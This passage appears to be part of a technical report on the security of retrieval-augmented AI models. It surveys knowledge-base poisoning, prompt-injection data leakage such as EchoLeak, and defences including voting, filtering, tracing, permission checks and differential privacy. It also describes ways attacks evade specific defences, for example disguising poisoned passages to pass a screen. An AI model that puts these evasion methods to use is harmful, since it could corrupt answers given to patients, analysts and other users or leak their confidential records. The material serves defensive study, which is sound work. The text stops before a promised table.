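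A small change to a figure can also reverse the assistant's answer. Suppose a bank will not lend to companies whose net debt exceeds three times their annual earnings. A company earns £600 million a year and has net debt of £1.2 billion, a ratio of 2. If someone swaps the two digits of the debt figure in an indexed document, making it £2.1 billion, the ratio rises to 3.5 and the assistant reports that the company fails the test. The altered document looks normal, and the model's arithmetic is correct.

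A model cannot reliably catch an altered number by checking it against other evidence. Venktesh and colleagues tested this in 2024 with QuanTemp, a collection of about 15,500 real claims involving numbers. The best method scored only 58 out of 100 on a version of the F1 measure. The claims were mostly ones that fact-checkers had already examined, not deliberately altered company accounts.

The closest test of manipulated financial news used older systems that predicted share prices from Twitter posts. In 2022, Xie and colleagues showed that adding one repost with a single word changed could mislead these systems, and increased a simulated portfolio's losses by 32%. The systems did not retrieve passages for a language model, but they shared an important weakness with a research assistant that reads the news, because outsiders can write the source material for both.

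False news can move markets. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced explosions at the White House. Share prices fell within minutes, and the S&P 500 briefly lost about $136 billion in value before recovering almost as quickly. This happened long before banks used RAG, so it is evidence only of motive and opportunity. A poisoned research index would also affect markets more slowly, since an analyst would normally read the assistant's answer before anyone traded on it.

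In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025), An, Zhang and Dredze of Bloomberg tested whether retrieval makes models more likely to answer harmful questions. They asked 11 models more than 5,000 such questions with and without passages from Wikipedia. Eight models gave more unsafe answers with retrieval. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

A model that is safe by itself could still produce an unsafe answer when given safe documents, so a bank cannot rely only on safety tests that the vendor ran on the model alone. The study did not test poisoning or leakage, and its questions were not specifically about finance. A related Bloomberg paper from the same year found that general-purpose safety filters missed most of the financial risks it considered, such as an assistant giving investment advice it was not supposed to give.

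Supervisors have so far mostly issued warnings and general guidance. In 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, listed cyber risk and poor data quality among AI's possible threats to the financial system. It also warned about many firms depending on the same few suppliers. A flaw in a widely used assistant could then expose several banks at once. That year, New York's financial regulator warned that AI systems can gather large amounts of confidential information in one place, making it more attractive to thieves. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee discussed data poisoning and prompt injection as ways to attack the AI that financial firms use.

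These statements describe credible risks, but they do not show how many poisoned indexes or leaking assistants there have been at banks. A bank may also have good reasons not to publicise an incident that did not harm its customers, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that nothing has happened.

### Counting incidents

OWASP publishes a list of the main security risks in applications built on language models. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For the *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, OWASP (2026) also tested that judgement against recorded incidents. ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Automated classifiers sorted 6,639 of them and left out the other 14% or so, which had too little detail.

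The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, because the project's leaders did not want one year of imperfect data to outweigh the judgment of people who work on these systems every day. The table shows six of the ten risks, with the position each would have had based on the incident data alone, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) and Respan (2026).

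| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Position on incidents alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Outside the top ten |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close to the vote |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | Not given |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the top |
| Hidden context exposure | 7 | 8 | Not given |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | Not given |

The final ranks do not reveal the missing positions. As a simplified example, suppose the score were just a weighted average of the two ranks:

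score = 0.75 × vote rank + 0.25 × incident rank

Fifth place for poisoning is compatible with many recorded cases or relatively few. A risk would score 5 if it came fourth in the vote and eighth in the incident data, or sixth in the vote and second in the incident data. Likewise, a risk could score 9 by coming ninth on both measures, or tenth in the vote and sixth on incidents.

The categories also do not match the terms used for RAG. According to Respan, data and model poisoning covers training, fine-tuning and embedding creation as well as retrieval. Its rank therefore would not show how common poisoned knowledge bases are, even if the incident data were perfect. Vector and embedding weaknesses include embedding inversion, retrieval across customers' data and searches that ignore permissions. Hidden instructions in a retrieved document belong mainly under prompt injection, but an analyst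 might reasonably file an attack like EchoLeak under information disclosure because it leaks data.

Some records describe no harm, because vulnerability databases include product flaws that researchers found before any known attack. EchoLeak has an entry even though Microsoft said no customers were affected. But a company that finds a forged page in its internal wiki will probably delete the page and tell nobody outside. The records are therefore more likely to include flaws in named products than misuse of one organisation's documents.

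OWASP explains the low count for prompt injection as a "defense effect". As Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports, the project believes that security teams work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach public databases. This is possible, but poor detection would produce the same low count. The number of recorded incidents is roughly

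recorded incidents = attempts × success rate × share detected and reported

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts. If 20 succeed and defenders detect and report half of those, the databases gain 10 incidents. The databases also gain 10 if 500 attempts succeed but defenders detect and report only 2% of them.

OWASP has some reason to favour the first explanation for prompt injection, because many teams know about the threat and test for it. The second explanation is more of a concern for poisoning, which routine tests can easily miss. Most organisations would need to log which passages each answer used, and investigate wrong answers as possible attacks, before their low incident counts meant much.

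## What stops poisoning, and at what cost?

No published defence stops every poisoning attack. The surest protection is to limit who can write to the knowledge base, because every such attack needs a planted or altered document. Filters can remove poison that looks unusual, but attackers can make it look ordinary. A model that answers from each retrieved passage separately can guarantee some correct answers, as long as useful genuine passages outnumber planted ones. The more thorough defences take several times longer to produce each answer.

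### Checking documents before they enter

Xu and colleagues' survey lists four defences that begin in the knowledge base, compared with 42 attacks. Two of the defences, RAGForensics and "Who Taught the Lie?", trace a bad answer to its source after the system has given it. Only the other two control what enters the knowledge base. D-RAG spreads provenance records and access control across several parties instead of one central database, and Proof-Carrying Answers uses cryptography to tie an answer to the origin of its evidence.

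Researchers may have published little on this stage because its main tools are old. A hospital can allow only two pharmacists to publish guidelines and require each to approve the other's changes. If a forged page has a one-in-ten chance of getting past each pharmacist, and they judge it independently, its chance of getting past both is one in a hundred. The second review adds almost no protection if both pharmacists check the page against the same forged source.

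Review takes staff time and delays urgent changes, and nobody can review every incoming email. A hospital could instead keep its reviewed guidelines in a separate index and answer questions about doses and fasting only from that index. It would have to build these restrictions itself. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *TriShieldRAG* that FAISS, a library for searching embeddings, does not track who owns a document or who may add one.

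A digital signature lets the system check that a document came from the named publisher and that nobody has changed it since. This would expose a price list altered after the supplier signed it, but not a wrong price the supplier signed by mistake or a forgery signed with the supplier's stolen key.

Signatures also do little against an insider with permission to edit. RAGShield, a defence by Mohanty and colleagues, addresses the case of an employee who changes one number in a genuine document, such as a tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500. The edit barely changes the document's embedding (the similarity between the two versions is above 0.999), so no filter based on embeddings will detect it. RAGShield instead extracts the numbers, compares them with several other sources and checks whether an update was due. It should work well for a listed company's debts, which appear in many places,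 and less well for an internal figure that appears in only one.

Automatic screening is cheaper than human review but easier to fool. TriShieldRAG scores each new document for suspicious features, reranks the retrieved passages by trust, and then has three language models vote on the answer. Mohanty and colleagues tested it on the full Natural Questions collection with the original PoisonedRAG passages. The attack's success rate fell from 79% to 1%, almost entirely because the first step blocked the planted passages for 99 of the 100 questions.

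The researchers then removed the copied question from the start of each poisoned passage and gave the document an ordinary title. All 500 of the poisoned documents they tested passed the screen. The attack now succeeded 62% of the time with the whole defence running and 56% with no defence. An attacker would need only a description of how the screen works to make these changes. The screen still had some value, because the passages that evaded it succeeded less often against an undefended system (56%) than the originals did (79%).

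### Filtering what the retriever finds

One of the oldest filters measures perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

Here n is the number of tokens and P is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. Gibberish has high perplexity, so this filter should catch the meaningless strings used in the earliest attacks on retrievers.

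Perplexity filtering fails against poison that a language model wrote. Mohanty and colleagues cite a test on PoisonedRAG in which the filter scored 0.25 on Natural Questions and 0.12 on MS MARCO. The score is the probability that a random poisoned passage has higher perplexity than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. The poisoned passages usually had lower perplexity than the clean ones, so a defender cannot assume that poison will have the higher perplexity. Yang and colleagues, whose reranker attacks were described earlier, found the opposite for their own passages. Average perplexity on Natural Questions was 55 for poisoned text and 32 for clean text, but the two ranges overlapped so much that any cut-off would either miss many poisoned passages or remove many clean ones.

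Other simple measures have similar weaknesses. Deleting exact duplicates removes none of PoisonedRAG's passages, because a language model wrote each one separately. Rewording the user's question before the search lowered the success rate of Yang and colleagues' black-box attack only from 63% to 53%. Mohanty and colleagues describe this kind of poison as "an ordinary, well-formed passage whose only defect is that it is false".

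Some newer filters look for traces of how an attack works. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, start from the fact that a PoisonedRAG passage has to match the question and also push one answer. Their method, FilterRAG, has a small language model answer the question from each passage in turn, and then calculates

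density = (occurrences of words that match the question or that answer) / (number of different words in the passage)

By default, FilterRAG discards passages with a density of 0.2 or more. Suppose a forged passage has 40 different words and 12 matches, a density of 0.3. If the attacker adds 40 new words that match nothing, the density falls to 0.15 and the passage gets through, although the padding may lower its rank. The filter could also discard a short, direct sentence from a genuine guideline. A second version, ML-FilterRAG, combines several measurements and is trained on labelled examples of poison, but those examples are modelled on PoisonedRAG. According to Mohanty and colleagues, nobody tested FilterRAG on an attacker who adapts to the property it measures.

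TrustRAG first groups the retrieved passages by their embeddings to find those that are too similar, since five texts written to support one falsehood tend to have similar embeddings. The model then assesses the remaining passages and resolves contradictions between them. The first step should offer little protection against attacks such as CorruptRAG, which plant only one passage, because there are no similar planted passages to group it with.

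Detectors that compare retrieval scores have the reverse problem. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, set one such detector to raise false alarms on about 1% of clean questions. With one planted passage among the five retrieved, it stopped 59 of the 60 answers that contained the attacker's claim. With five planted passages, it stopped none, probably because there were no ordinary passages left to compare them with.

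**Weighting sources.** A system can also give more influence to passages from reliable sources. RA-RAG weights each source by its credibility. *ReliabilityRAG* looks for a large set of retrieved documents that do not contradict one another, favours the more reliable ones, and offers a proof of robustness when the attacker controls a limited number of documents. Suppose a hospital gives its reviewed protocol a weight of 1 and files in the shared folder a weight of 0.2. The protocol would still outweigh three forged files, which have a combined weight of 0.6. However, somebody has to set the weights and keep them up to date, and an attacker gains more by getting false text onto a source with a high weight, such as a popular page that anyone can edit.

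**Removing one passage at a time.** Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, test each retrieved passage by leaving it out and generating the answer again. Each passage gets a score:

A = (1 − s) + 0.5 × max(0, ΔH)

In this formula, s is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, and ΔH is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is missing. The system discards the passage with the highest score. With five passages, this takes six runs of the generator instead of one.

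No attack succeeded in the defended tests, but the same attacks had succeeded only 3% to 10% of the time without a defence. Kumar and colleagues did not test PoisonedRAG or an attacker who optimises text against the retriever. They acknowledge that two passages with the same falsehood would defeat the filter, because removing either one leaves the answer unchanged. The filter may also discard the passage the nurse needs if it is the only one retrieved that contains the correct fasting time, because removing it would change the answer a great deal.

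### Answering from each passage separately

A generator normally reads all the retrieved passages together, so one persuasive falsehood can affect how it treats the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately, so that a planted passage can corrupt only the answer drawn from it, and then combines the answers.

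For a multiple-choice question, the system can count how many retrieved passages lead to each answer and choose the most common one. Suppose it retrieves ten genuine passages, of which seven lead to the correct answer and three to the same wrong one. Planted passages push out the lowest-ranked genuine ones, and in the worst case, all the passages pushed out supported the correct answer.

| Planted passages | Genuine votes left (correct to wrong) | Final vote | Result |
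|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 to 3 | 7 to 3 | Correct |
| 1 | 6 to 3 | 6 to 4 | Correct |
| 2 | 5 to 3 | 5 to 5 | Tie |
| 3 | 4 to 3 | 4 to 6 | Wrong |
| 10 | None | 0 to 10 | Wrong |

The answer is certain to survive c planted passages if, among the genuine passages left,

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > c

With one planted passage, the lead of 3 is greater than 1, but with two, the lead of 2 is not greater than 2. This holds whatever the planted passages contain and however much the attacker knows about the system, so the defender does not have to guess the form of the next attack.

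The last row of the table shows the situation that PoisonedRAG is designed to create, in which every retrieved passage is planted. Counting the votes differently cannot help then, because none of them contains the correct answer.

Open questions are harder to count because "six hours" and "stop eating six hours before" are the same answer in different words. For these, one version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and keeps those that reach the threshold

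μ = min(0.2 × n, 3)

where n is the number of passages that produced an answer rather than "I don't know". The model then writes the final answer from the surviving keywords alone. If eight passages produce an answer, the threshold is 1.6, so a false keyword from a single passage does not survive. If only five do, the threshold is 1 and the false keyword gets through. Another version combines the model's probabilities for each next token, which suits longer answers better.

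Xiang and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of questions the system is guaranteed to answer correctly when an attacker controls one of the ten retrieved passages. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news.

| Test | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 78–81% | 69–71% |
| RealtimeQA, open answers | 61–71% | 31–38% |
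| Natural Questions | 53–62% | 26–36% |

Certified accuracy is a lower bound, so the system may do better against a particular attack. On the open questions, one model had a certified accuracy of 38% with the keyword version but answered 72% correctly under each of the two attacks tested. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. The guarantee weakens as the attacker controls more passages, and it disappears when five of the ten are planted.

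The method needs several genuine passages that each contain the answer. If a hospital states its fasting rule in only one protocol, the correct answer gets one vote, and a single forged page is enough to tie it. Retrieving more passages helps only if the extra ones also contain the rule. The method also works better for simple facts than for questions whose answers combine several documents, because no single passage supports the full answer to such a question.

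Asking several models gives much less protection if they all read the same passages. The last step of TriShieldRAG used Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2. When all the retrieved text was poisoned, their agreement reached 0.96 and the attack succeeded nearly 99% of the time. The middle step favoured passages that agreed with others, but PoisonedRAG's passages agree with one another more than most genuine ones do. On Natural Questions, this measure began to favour poisoned passages once they made up about 21% of those retrieved. Mohanty and colleagues had first assumed the threshold was 50%. The attack succeeded 13% of the time when one passage in five was planted and 42% when two were.

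In Cordon-MAS, another system that Mohanty and colleagues describe, one model extracts factual claims from the retrieved text, a second checks them against each other, and the model that writes the answer receives only the verified claims. This should remove hidden instructions and persuasive phrasing, but a false claim repeated in several planted passages could still pass the check. Each question requires three or four model calls in sequence.

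### Stronger attacks on the same defences

Yang and colleagues tested RobustRAG and TrustRAG on a system that already had a reranker, with Natural Questions and five planted documents per question.

| | Reranker only | With RobustRAG | With TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 34.8% | 28.8% | 21.8% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten as prose | 27.2% | 24.4% | 18.8% |
| New black-box attack | 63.0% | 62.4% | 36.0% |
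| New white-box attack | 72.2% | 69.2% | 48.0% |
| Minutes per 100 questions | 3.38 | 25.33 | 16.75 |

RobustRAG hardly affected the new attacks. This is consistent with its guarantee, which applies only when planted passages are in the minority. Before the defence was applied, the white-box attack supplied an average of 4.2 of the five retrieved passages. TrustRAG did better, as one would expect from a method that looks for groups of similar passages. The attacker had not adapted the planted text to either defence, so the attacks' success rates could rise further.

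The running times work out to about 2 seconds per question with the reranker alone, 15 with RobustRAG and 10 with TrustRAG. RobustRAG's 7.5-fold slowdown is about twice the largest its developers reported, probably because the hardware and settings differed. A pharmacist checking a dose might accept a 15-second wait, but a busy customer-service assistant would need several times the computing power.

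A defence can also create wrong answers. Dahal and Xiong compared answers to the same questions with and without each defence. If P is the share of questions on which the defence removes the attacker's answer, and J is the share on which the attacker's answer appears only with the defence, then the net benefit is

N = P − J

On 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each, TrustRAG reduced the number of responses that endorsed the attacker's answer from 35 to 11, as classified by a language model. Counting every response that mentioned the answer showed no net benefit, because TrustRAG removed it from 20 responses and introduced it in 20 others. Dahal and Xiong read those 40 responses and confirmed 16 of the removals but only 6 of the introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the model had mentioned the false claim while questioning or rejecting it.

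The simplest defence in Dahal and Xiong's study, an instruction telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence, made poisoning more effective. With one planted passage, the share of responses that endorsed the attacker's answer rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. Organisations should therefore test the effect of such a warning before adding it.

Surveys disagree about how often researchers test defences against attackers who know how they work. Xu and colleagues found few such tests beyond those of RobustRAG and RAGShield. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) covers 47 works on poisoning, injection and provenance, and rates such testing as a low concern in 51% of them. The two surveys chose different works and judged them by different standards. The second also reports that adaptive attackers routinely defeat defences that had seemed to work.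 In one case, a white-box version of PoisonedRAG made document detectors miss up to about 96% of the poison.

Attacks on questions nobody has asked yet have received even less attention. Of the 56 defence studies in Xu and colleagues' survey, only DP-SynRAG and SEAL-Tag address unknown future questions or records, and both protect against leakage. Therefore, none of the survey's poisoning defences is designed mainly for a topic-wide attack like Topic-FlipRAG.

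### Tracing and removing the poison

When a nurse reports a wrong fasting time, staff have to find the passage that caused the error. RAGForensics repeatedly prompts a language model to identify which of the retrieved texts led to the bad answer. "Who Taught the Lie?" gives each passage a responsibility score based on how it ranked and how it relates to the answer. Both methods depend on someone noticing that the answer was wrong.

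Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, introduced TRACE, which can run before the model answers. It measures how strongly each token x in a passage affects the probability that the model will begin its reply with a fixed phrase, y, such as "Yes, the answer is:":

influence(x) = ‖∇ₓ log P(y | passage)‖

The gradient, ∇ₓ, shows how much a small change to the token's embedding would change that probability. TRACE then works in three steps:

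1. It finds the five most influential tokens in each retrieved passage, ignoring punctuation, very common words and words from the question.
2. It keeps words and phrases that appear among these in at least four of the five passages.
3. It repeats the measurement with each of those phrases in place of y, and raises an alarm if the same influential tokens recur in at least three passages.

With these settings, TRACE detected 88% of PoisonedRAG attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. If 10 of 10,000 questions were attacked, it would catch about 9 of them and also flag about 1,300 clean ones. In a comparison with RAGForensics, TRACE used more sensitive settings and detected 95% to 100% of attacks, while RAGForensics detected 85% to 99%. With Llama-3.1-8B, TRACE took about 1.2 seconds per question and RAGForensics took 9. On two of the three datasets, TRACE also identified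 at least part of the attacker's intended answer about 90% of the time. Knowing that answer could help staff search for other documents from the same attack.

TRACE looks for repetition, so it can also flag clean passages that agree with each other. False alarms rose to 39% on 17 sets of clean passages chosen because at least three passages supported the same correct answer. An attack that plants only one document should escape detection, because its false answer does not recur in four passages. The defender also needs access to the model's parameters to calculate the gradients, which rules out most commercial models.

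Once staff have found the document, they must also delete the passages, embeddings and summaries that the system derived from it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants that keep long-term memories, also lists logs, cached prompts, shared memories and learned skills. Mohanty and colleagues point out that a cached answer can remain after the poisoned document is deleted, so the nurse could still receive the same wrong fasting time.

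*Lightfoot* (2026) presents a graph-based system that avoids much of this problem by recording which passages support each fact. If G(D) is the store built from documents D, and D consists of the documents to keep, A, and those to delete, B, then

deleting B from G(D) gives G(A)

Deleting documents leaves the store exactly as if the system had never indexed them, because no record comes from a model call that read several passages at once. Deletion also clears the related caches and invalidates any topic summaries that covered the deleted documents.

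Ordinary vector databases may not achieve this even when deletion works correctly. Many of them link each embedding to its neighbours in a graph to speed up search. *Ghost Echoes* (2026) reports that a deleted document can still measurably affect which of the remaining passages a search returns. The search no longer returns the false text itself, so this is a smaller problem than a poisoned summary or cache.

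Rebuilding the index from the remaining documents is a simple alternative. On one workstation graphics card, Mohanty and colleagues took 66 minutes to compute embeddings for 5.2 million passages and 2 minutes to build the index. An organisation with a smaller collection could do this overnight after any serious incident, but it would still have to clear caches, summaries and saved memories separately.

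Thorough deletion can also destroy evidence. *Lightfoot* removes log entries that cite a deleted document, which is right when a patient asks a hospital to erase a letter. After a poisoning attack, the hospital needs those entries to find out which staff received the false fasting time and which patients it affected, so it should save a protected copy of them before deleting anything.

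## What limits leakage, and at what cost?

The most reliable way to keep a document from an unauthorised user is never to retrieve it for them. Permission checks do this with almost no delay, and commercial assistants already use them. They do not help when an attacker manipulates an authorised user's assistant into leaking documents that user can read, or when an assistant must draw on private records to answer questions from the public. Differential privacy is meant for the second case, but it makes answers less accurate, especially about facts that only a few documents contain.

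### Checking permissions before retrieval

Let D_u be the documents that user u may read. A permission-aware system answers from those alone:

y = G(q, R(q, D_u))

If retrieval excludes a letter that a receptionist is not allowed to read, the letter does not affect the answers the receptionist gets, provided that caches and keyword statistics exclude it too.

A common alternative is to retrieve the top-k passages from the whole collection and then remove those the user may not see. *Protection Is Not One Event* cites a test in which this method exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. Even if the filter catches every restricted passage before the model reads it, the text may already be in a log. Late filtering can also make the answer worse. If four of the top five passages are restricted, the receptionist's answer rests on one passage, although permitted passages further down the ranking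 might have been useful. Checking the finished answer is harder still, because the checker has to recognise a secret even when it is paraphrased.

Mu and colleagues report that RAG systems in practice typically assign permissions by role, such as nurse or pharmacist. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes two common ways to apply these permissions. The system can label each passage and filter by label during the search, or keep a separate index for each group of users. Separate indexes still protect one customer's data from another if a programmer forgets the filter, but they duplicate shared documents and take more work to maintain.

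The database can also enforce the rule itself, so that it never returns the forbidden rows. *Protection Is Not One Event* cites a test in which this cut leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. That is a difference of about two queries, so the way the method works is a better reason to trust it than the test result.

A language model is a poor substitute for such a rule. *ARBITER* (2025) uses one to judge whether a user's role permits a request. It decided correctly on 85% of the 389 test queries, which leaves about 58 wrong decisions. Its F1 score was 0.89, compared with 0.93 to 0.94 for a simple fixed filter.

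Permissions also go out of date. If the index copies them from the file server each midnight, a nurse who leaves the oncology ward at noon can still query the ward's files until then. Checking permissions on the file server for every query closes that gap but adds a delay and another service that can fail. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing company AI, recommends access rights that expire and a record of each decision, including who asked, which version of the source they asked for and why the system allowed or refused access.

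Assistants that query databases need to check permissions even earlier. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) argues for doing this outside the language model and before the assistant offers a choice of records. Otherwise, when a receptionist asks about "Mrs Khan", the assistant might ask whether she means the Mrs Khan in oncology, and so disclose information the receptionist isn't allowed to see.

### Checking every step through a graph

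Some systems search by embedding and then follow links to related material. Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, tested such a system with 1,000 invented documents belonging to four organisations. The embedding search checked permissions and leaked nothing. The system then used the people, suppliers and computer systems named in each retrieved passage to find other passages that named them. When this second stage did not check permissions, 334 of 350 ordinary questions brought in unauthorised material, although nobody had planted anything. On average, the user had no right to see 16 of the about 110 items that reached the model.

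The rate was 69.5% for the Enron emails, where departments were treated as separate customers, and 8.5% for company filings, where fewer names linked the groups. These rates measure what reached the model, which would not repeat all of it in its answers.

Checking the permissions of every item reached through the graph cut leakage to zero in all three collections and added less than a millisecond. It also reduced the number of items given to the model from about 110 to 56. Only 16 of the 54 items removed were leaks. Most of the others were probably entries for shared names, which fail the check because they belong to no organisation.

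Thornton ran the check after the system had finished following links. Thornton suggests that stopping at each forbidden item would be just as secure and more efficient. But under the same rule, the search would also stop at every shared name and miss the permitted passages beyond it. To avoid this, designers would have to let the search pass through names without showing them to the model.

A filter that looks only for copied text would miss much of what graph systems leak. Liu, Zhang and Wang found in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that these systems may leak less raw text but are much more vulnerable to extraction of names and the relationships between them.

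### Instructions, authorised users and outgoing routes

Telling the model to keep a secret is weak because the secret is already in its input. Arzanipour and colleagues describe instructions not to copy documents as "only marginally effective". An attacker can also keep trying. If an instruction works 95% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one leak in 50 attempts is

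1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

Permissions can also fail when the user is entitled to see everything the assistant retrieves. In EchoLeak, every check passed, but the assistant's answer carried confidential text to someone else.

An authorised user may also learn more than any single document reveals. Mu and colleagues warn that a model can infer sensitive information from fragments that are harmless separately. For example, an assistant might combine a cancelled lease, a recruitment freeze and a lawyer's diary to work out that an office is closing. They recommend a further permission check before the text reaches the generator, but that check would not stop this inference if the user is allowed to read all three documents.

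The most direct defense against attacks like EchoLeak is to close the routes by which an answer can send data out. The assistant's web page can block images from outside addresses. It can also remove links, or keep only those that appear word for word in a trusted document, so that the model cannot write a secret into a new address. If the assistant can send email or call other services, the company can limit the destinations and ask the user to approve each message.

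Microsoft and Salesforce already use such controls, but the attacks described earlier bypassed them through gaps such as an approved domain whose registration had lapsed. The main drawbacks are missing images, broken links and extra clicks. People may also approve messages without reading them if they get too many approval requests.

### What differential privacy promises

A hospital may want a public assistant to learn from patients' letters without revealing any one letter. Permissions cannot achieve this, because members of the public may read none of them. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one document can change the system's output. Let D and D′ be two collections that differ by one document, and let M be a system that involves some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of outputs S,

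Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

S could be all the answers that mention a certain diagnosis. Suppose the chance of such an answer is 10% without a patient's letter in the database. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, adding the letter can raise that chance to at most 11.1%. A smaller ε gives more privacy, while δ allows a small probability of exceeding the limit.

The guarantee applies to each document separately, and one person may have several. If a patient has nine letters in the collection, the limit on privacy loss for all nine together is nine times ε.

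### Why noisy ranking does not make retrieval private

Arzanipour and colleagues propose adding random noise to each document's similarity score and retrieving the k documents with the highest noisy scores. They state that this makes the retriever differentially private, and that the generator's answers are therefore private too.

The claim fails because the retriever's output includes the documents themselves. Take a letter d*, and let S be every set of retrieved documents that contains it. Let p be the probability that the retriever returns d* when the letter is in the collection. When it is not, that probability is zero, however much noise the system adds. The definition then requires

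p ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, so δ ≥ p

If a question about the letter retrieves it 80% of the time, δ must be at least 0.8, which is no useful protection.

More noise cannot fix this. The retrieval probabilities of all n documents add up to k, so at least one document has a probability of k/n or more, even if the system picks documents at random. If it retrieves five of 10,000 documents, δ cannot be below 0.0005. That is too high, because a system that published each document in full with probability 0.0005 would also satisfy the definition, and it would publish five documents on average.

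The noise would also make the search unreliable. In the earlier fasting example, the anaesthesia passage scored 0.80 and the canteen passage 0.35. With the paper's noise at ε = 1, the canteen passage would outrank the anaesthesia passage about 39% of the time.

Noisy ranking works when the candidates are public and the private records affect only their scores. A hospital could use it to choose the most common diagnosis from a published list, because every item on the list could be chosen with or without a given patient's record. The failed proof means that the answer has no privacy guarantee, but it won't necessarily leak, since a generator might ignore the letter.

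The paper's limit on membership inference has a separate error. It states that the attacker's advantage is at most δ, leaving out ε. Let a be the probability that the attacker says "stored" when the document is stored, and b the probability of saying so when it is absent. With δ = 0, differential privacy gives

a ≤ e^ε · b and 1 − b ≤ e^ε · (1 − a)

The difference a − b is largest when both sides are equal in each case, which gives

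a − b ≤ (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

| ε | Largest possible advantage, a − b | Largest share of correct guesses, if half the documents are stored |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 73.1% |
| 5 | 0.987 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 99.995% |

The paper's formula would give an advantage of zero in every row. The last row matters most in practice because most of the RAG experiments below use ε = 10. At that level the definition rules out almost nothing, so any confidence has to come from testing actual attacks.

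### Adding noise to votes

Koga, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy*, avoid the problem with noisy ranking by never releasing the retrieved documents. Their method, DPVoteRAG, writes each answer one token at a time:

1. The system retrieves 30 to 50 documents and gives each one to a separate copy of the model, called a voter.
2. Each voter proposes the next token.
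3. The system counts the votes, adds noise to the leading counts and outputs the winner.

One document can change only one vote. The noise can therefore hide its influence, as long as many other documents support the same token.

Every token that DPVoteRAG generates uses up some of the privacy budget, the total ε the operator allows. When asked what type of literature *The Great Gatsby* is, it generated "The Great Gatsby is a" and ran out of budget before the word "novel". An improved version, DPSparseVoteRAG, also runs the model without any documents. If enough voters agree with the next token from that run, the system uses it and saves the budget for words that depend on the documents.

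| Total ε for one question | DPVoteRAG | DPSparseVoteRAG |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 48% |
| 10 | 49% | 57% |
| 20 | 51% | 60% |
| 40 | 51% | 61% |

The table shows the best accuracy on 100 trivia questions with a small model, OPT-1.3B. Koga and colleagues excluded questions with fewer than 20 relevant documents because the method would probably fail on them. A hospital's only fasting protocol, for example, would get one vote in 50. The method needs up to 51 model runs for every token, which takes a lot of computation even when the runs happen in parallel.

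With ε = 10, a membership attack on medical conversations did no better than chance. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee protection against other attacks.

### The effect of many questions

The budget in those experiments covers a single question. If each answer uses ε, the simplest guarantee for T answers is T × ε, so 100 questions at ε = 10 use 1,000. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Private-RAG* that the earlier method needed a total ε of more than 1,000 to match the accuracy their method reached at about 10.

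Wu and colleagues give each document its own privacy budget. A question uses budget only from documents that score above a relevance threshold, and the system stops using a document once its budget runs out. In the main tests, each document could contribute to only one question. This works for unrelated questions that need different documents. At a total ε of 10, the method beat the same models without retrieval in most cases.

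This method suits a hospital poorly because many nurses ask the same question, and only the first would get an answer based on the fasting protocol. Wu and colleagues suggest reusing earlier private answers, which consumes no more of the privacy budget, but any mistake in the first answer would persist.

They also tested the question-based membership attack IA. Its score, the probability of ranking a stored document above an absent one, fell from about 0.6 to 0.5, which is no better than chance. The attack was weak to begin with, so the drop is limited evidence of protection.

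### Building a synthetic collection once

*Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Mori, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2025) describes DP-SynRAG, a method that uses the whole privacy budget before anyone asks a question. It groups documents by keywords, which it chooses using noisy counts. A language model then rewrites each group as one new text, while the system caps each document's influence on every token. Users search only the new texts, so further questions cause no additional privacy loss.

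The next table shows accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is for an existing method that adds noise to every answer.

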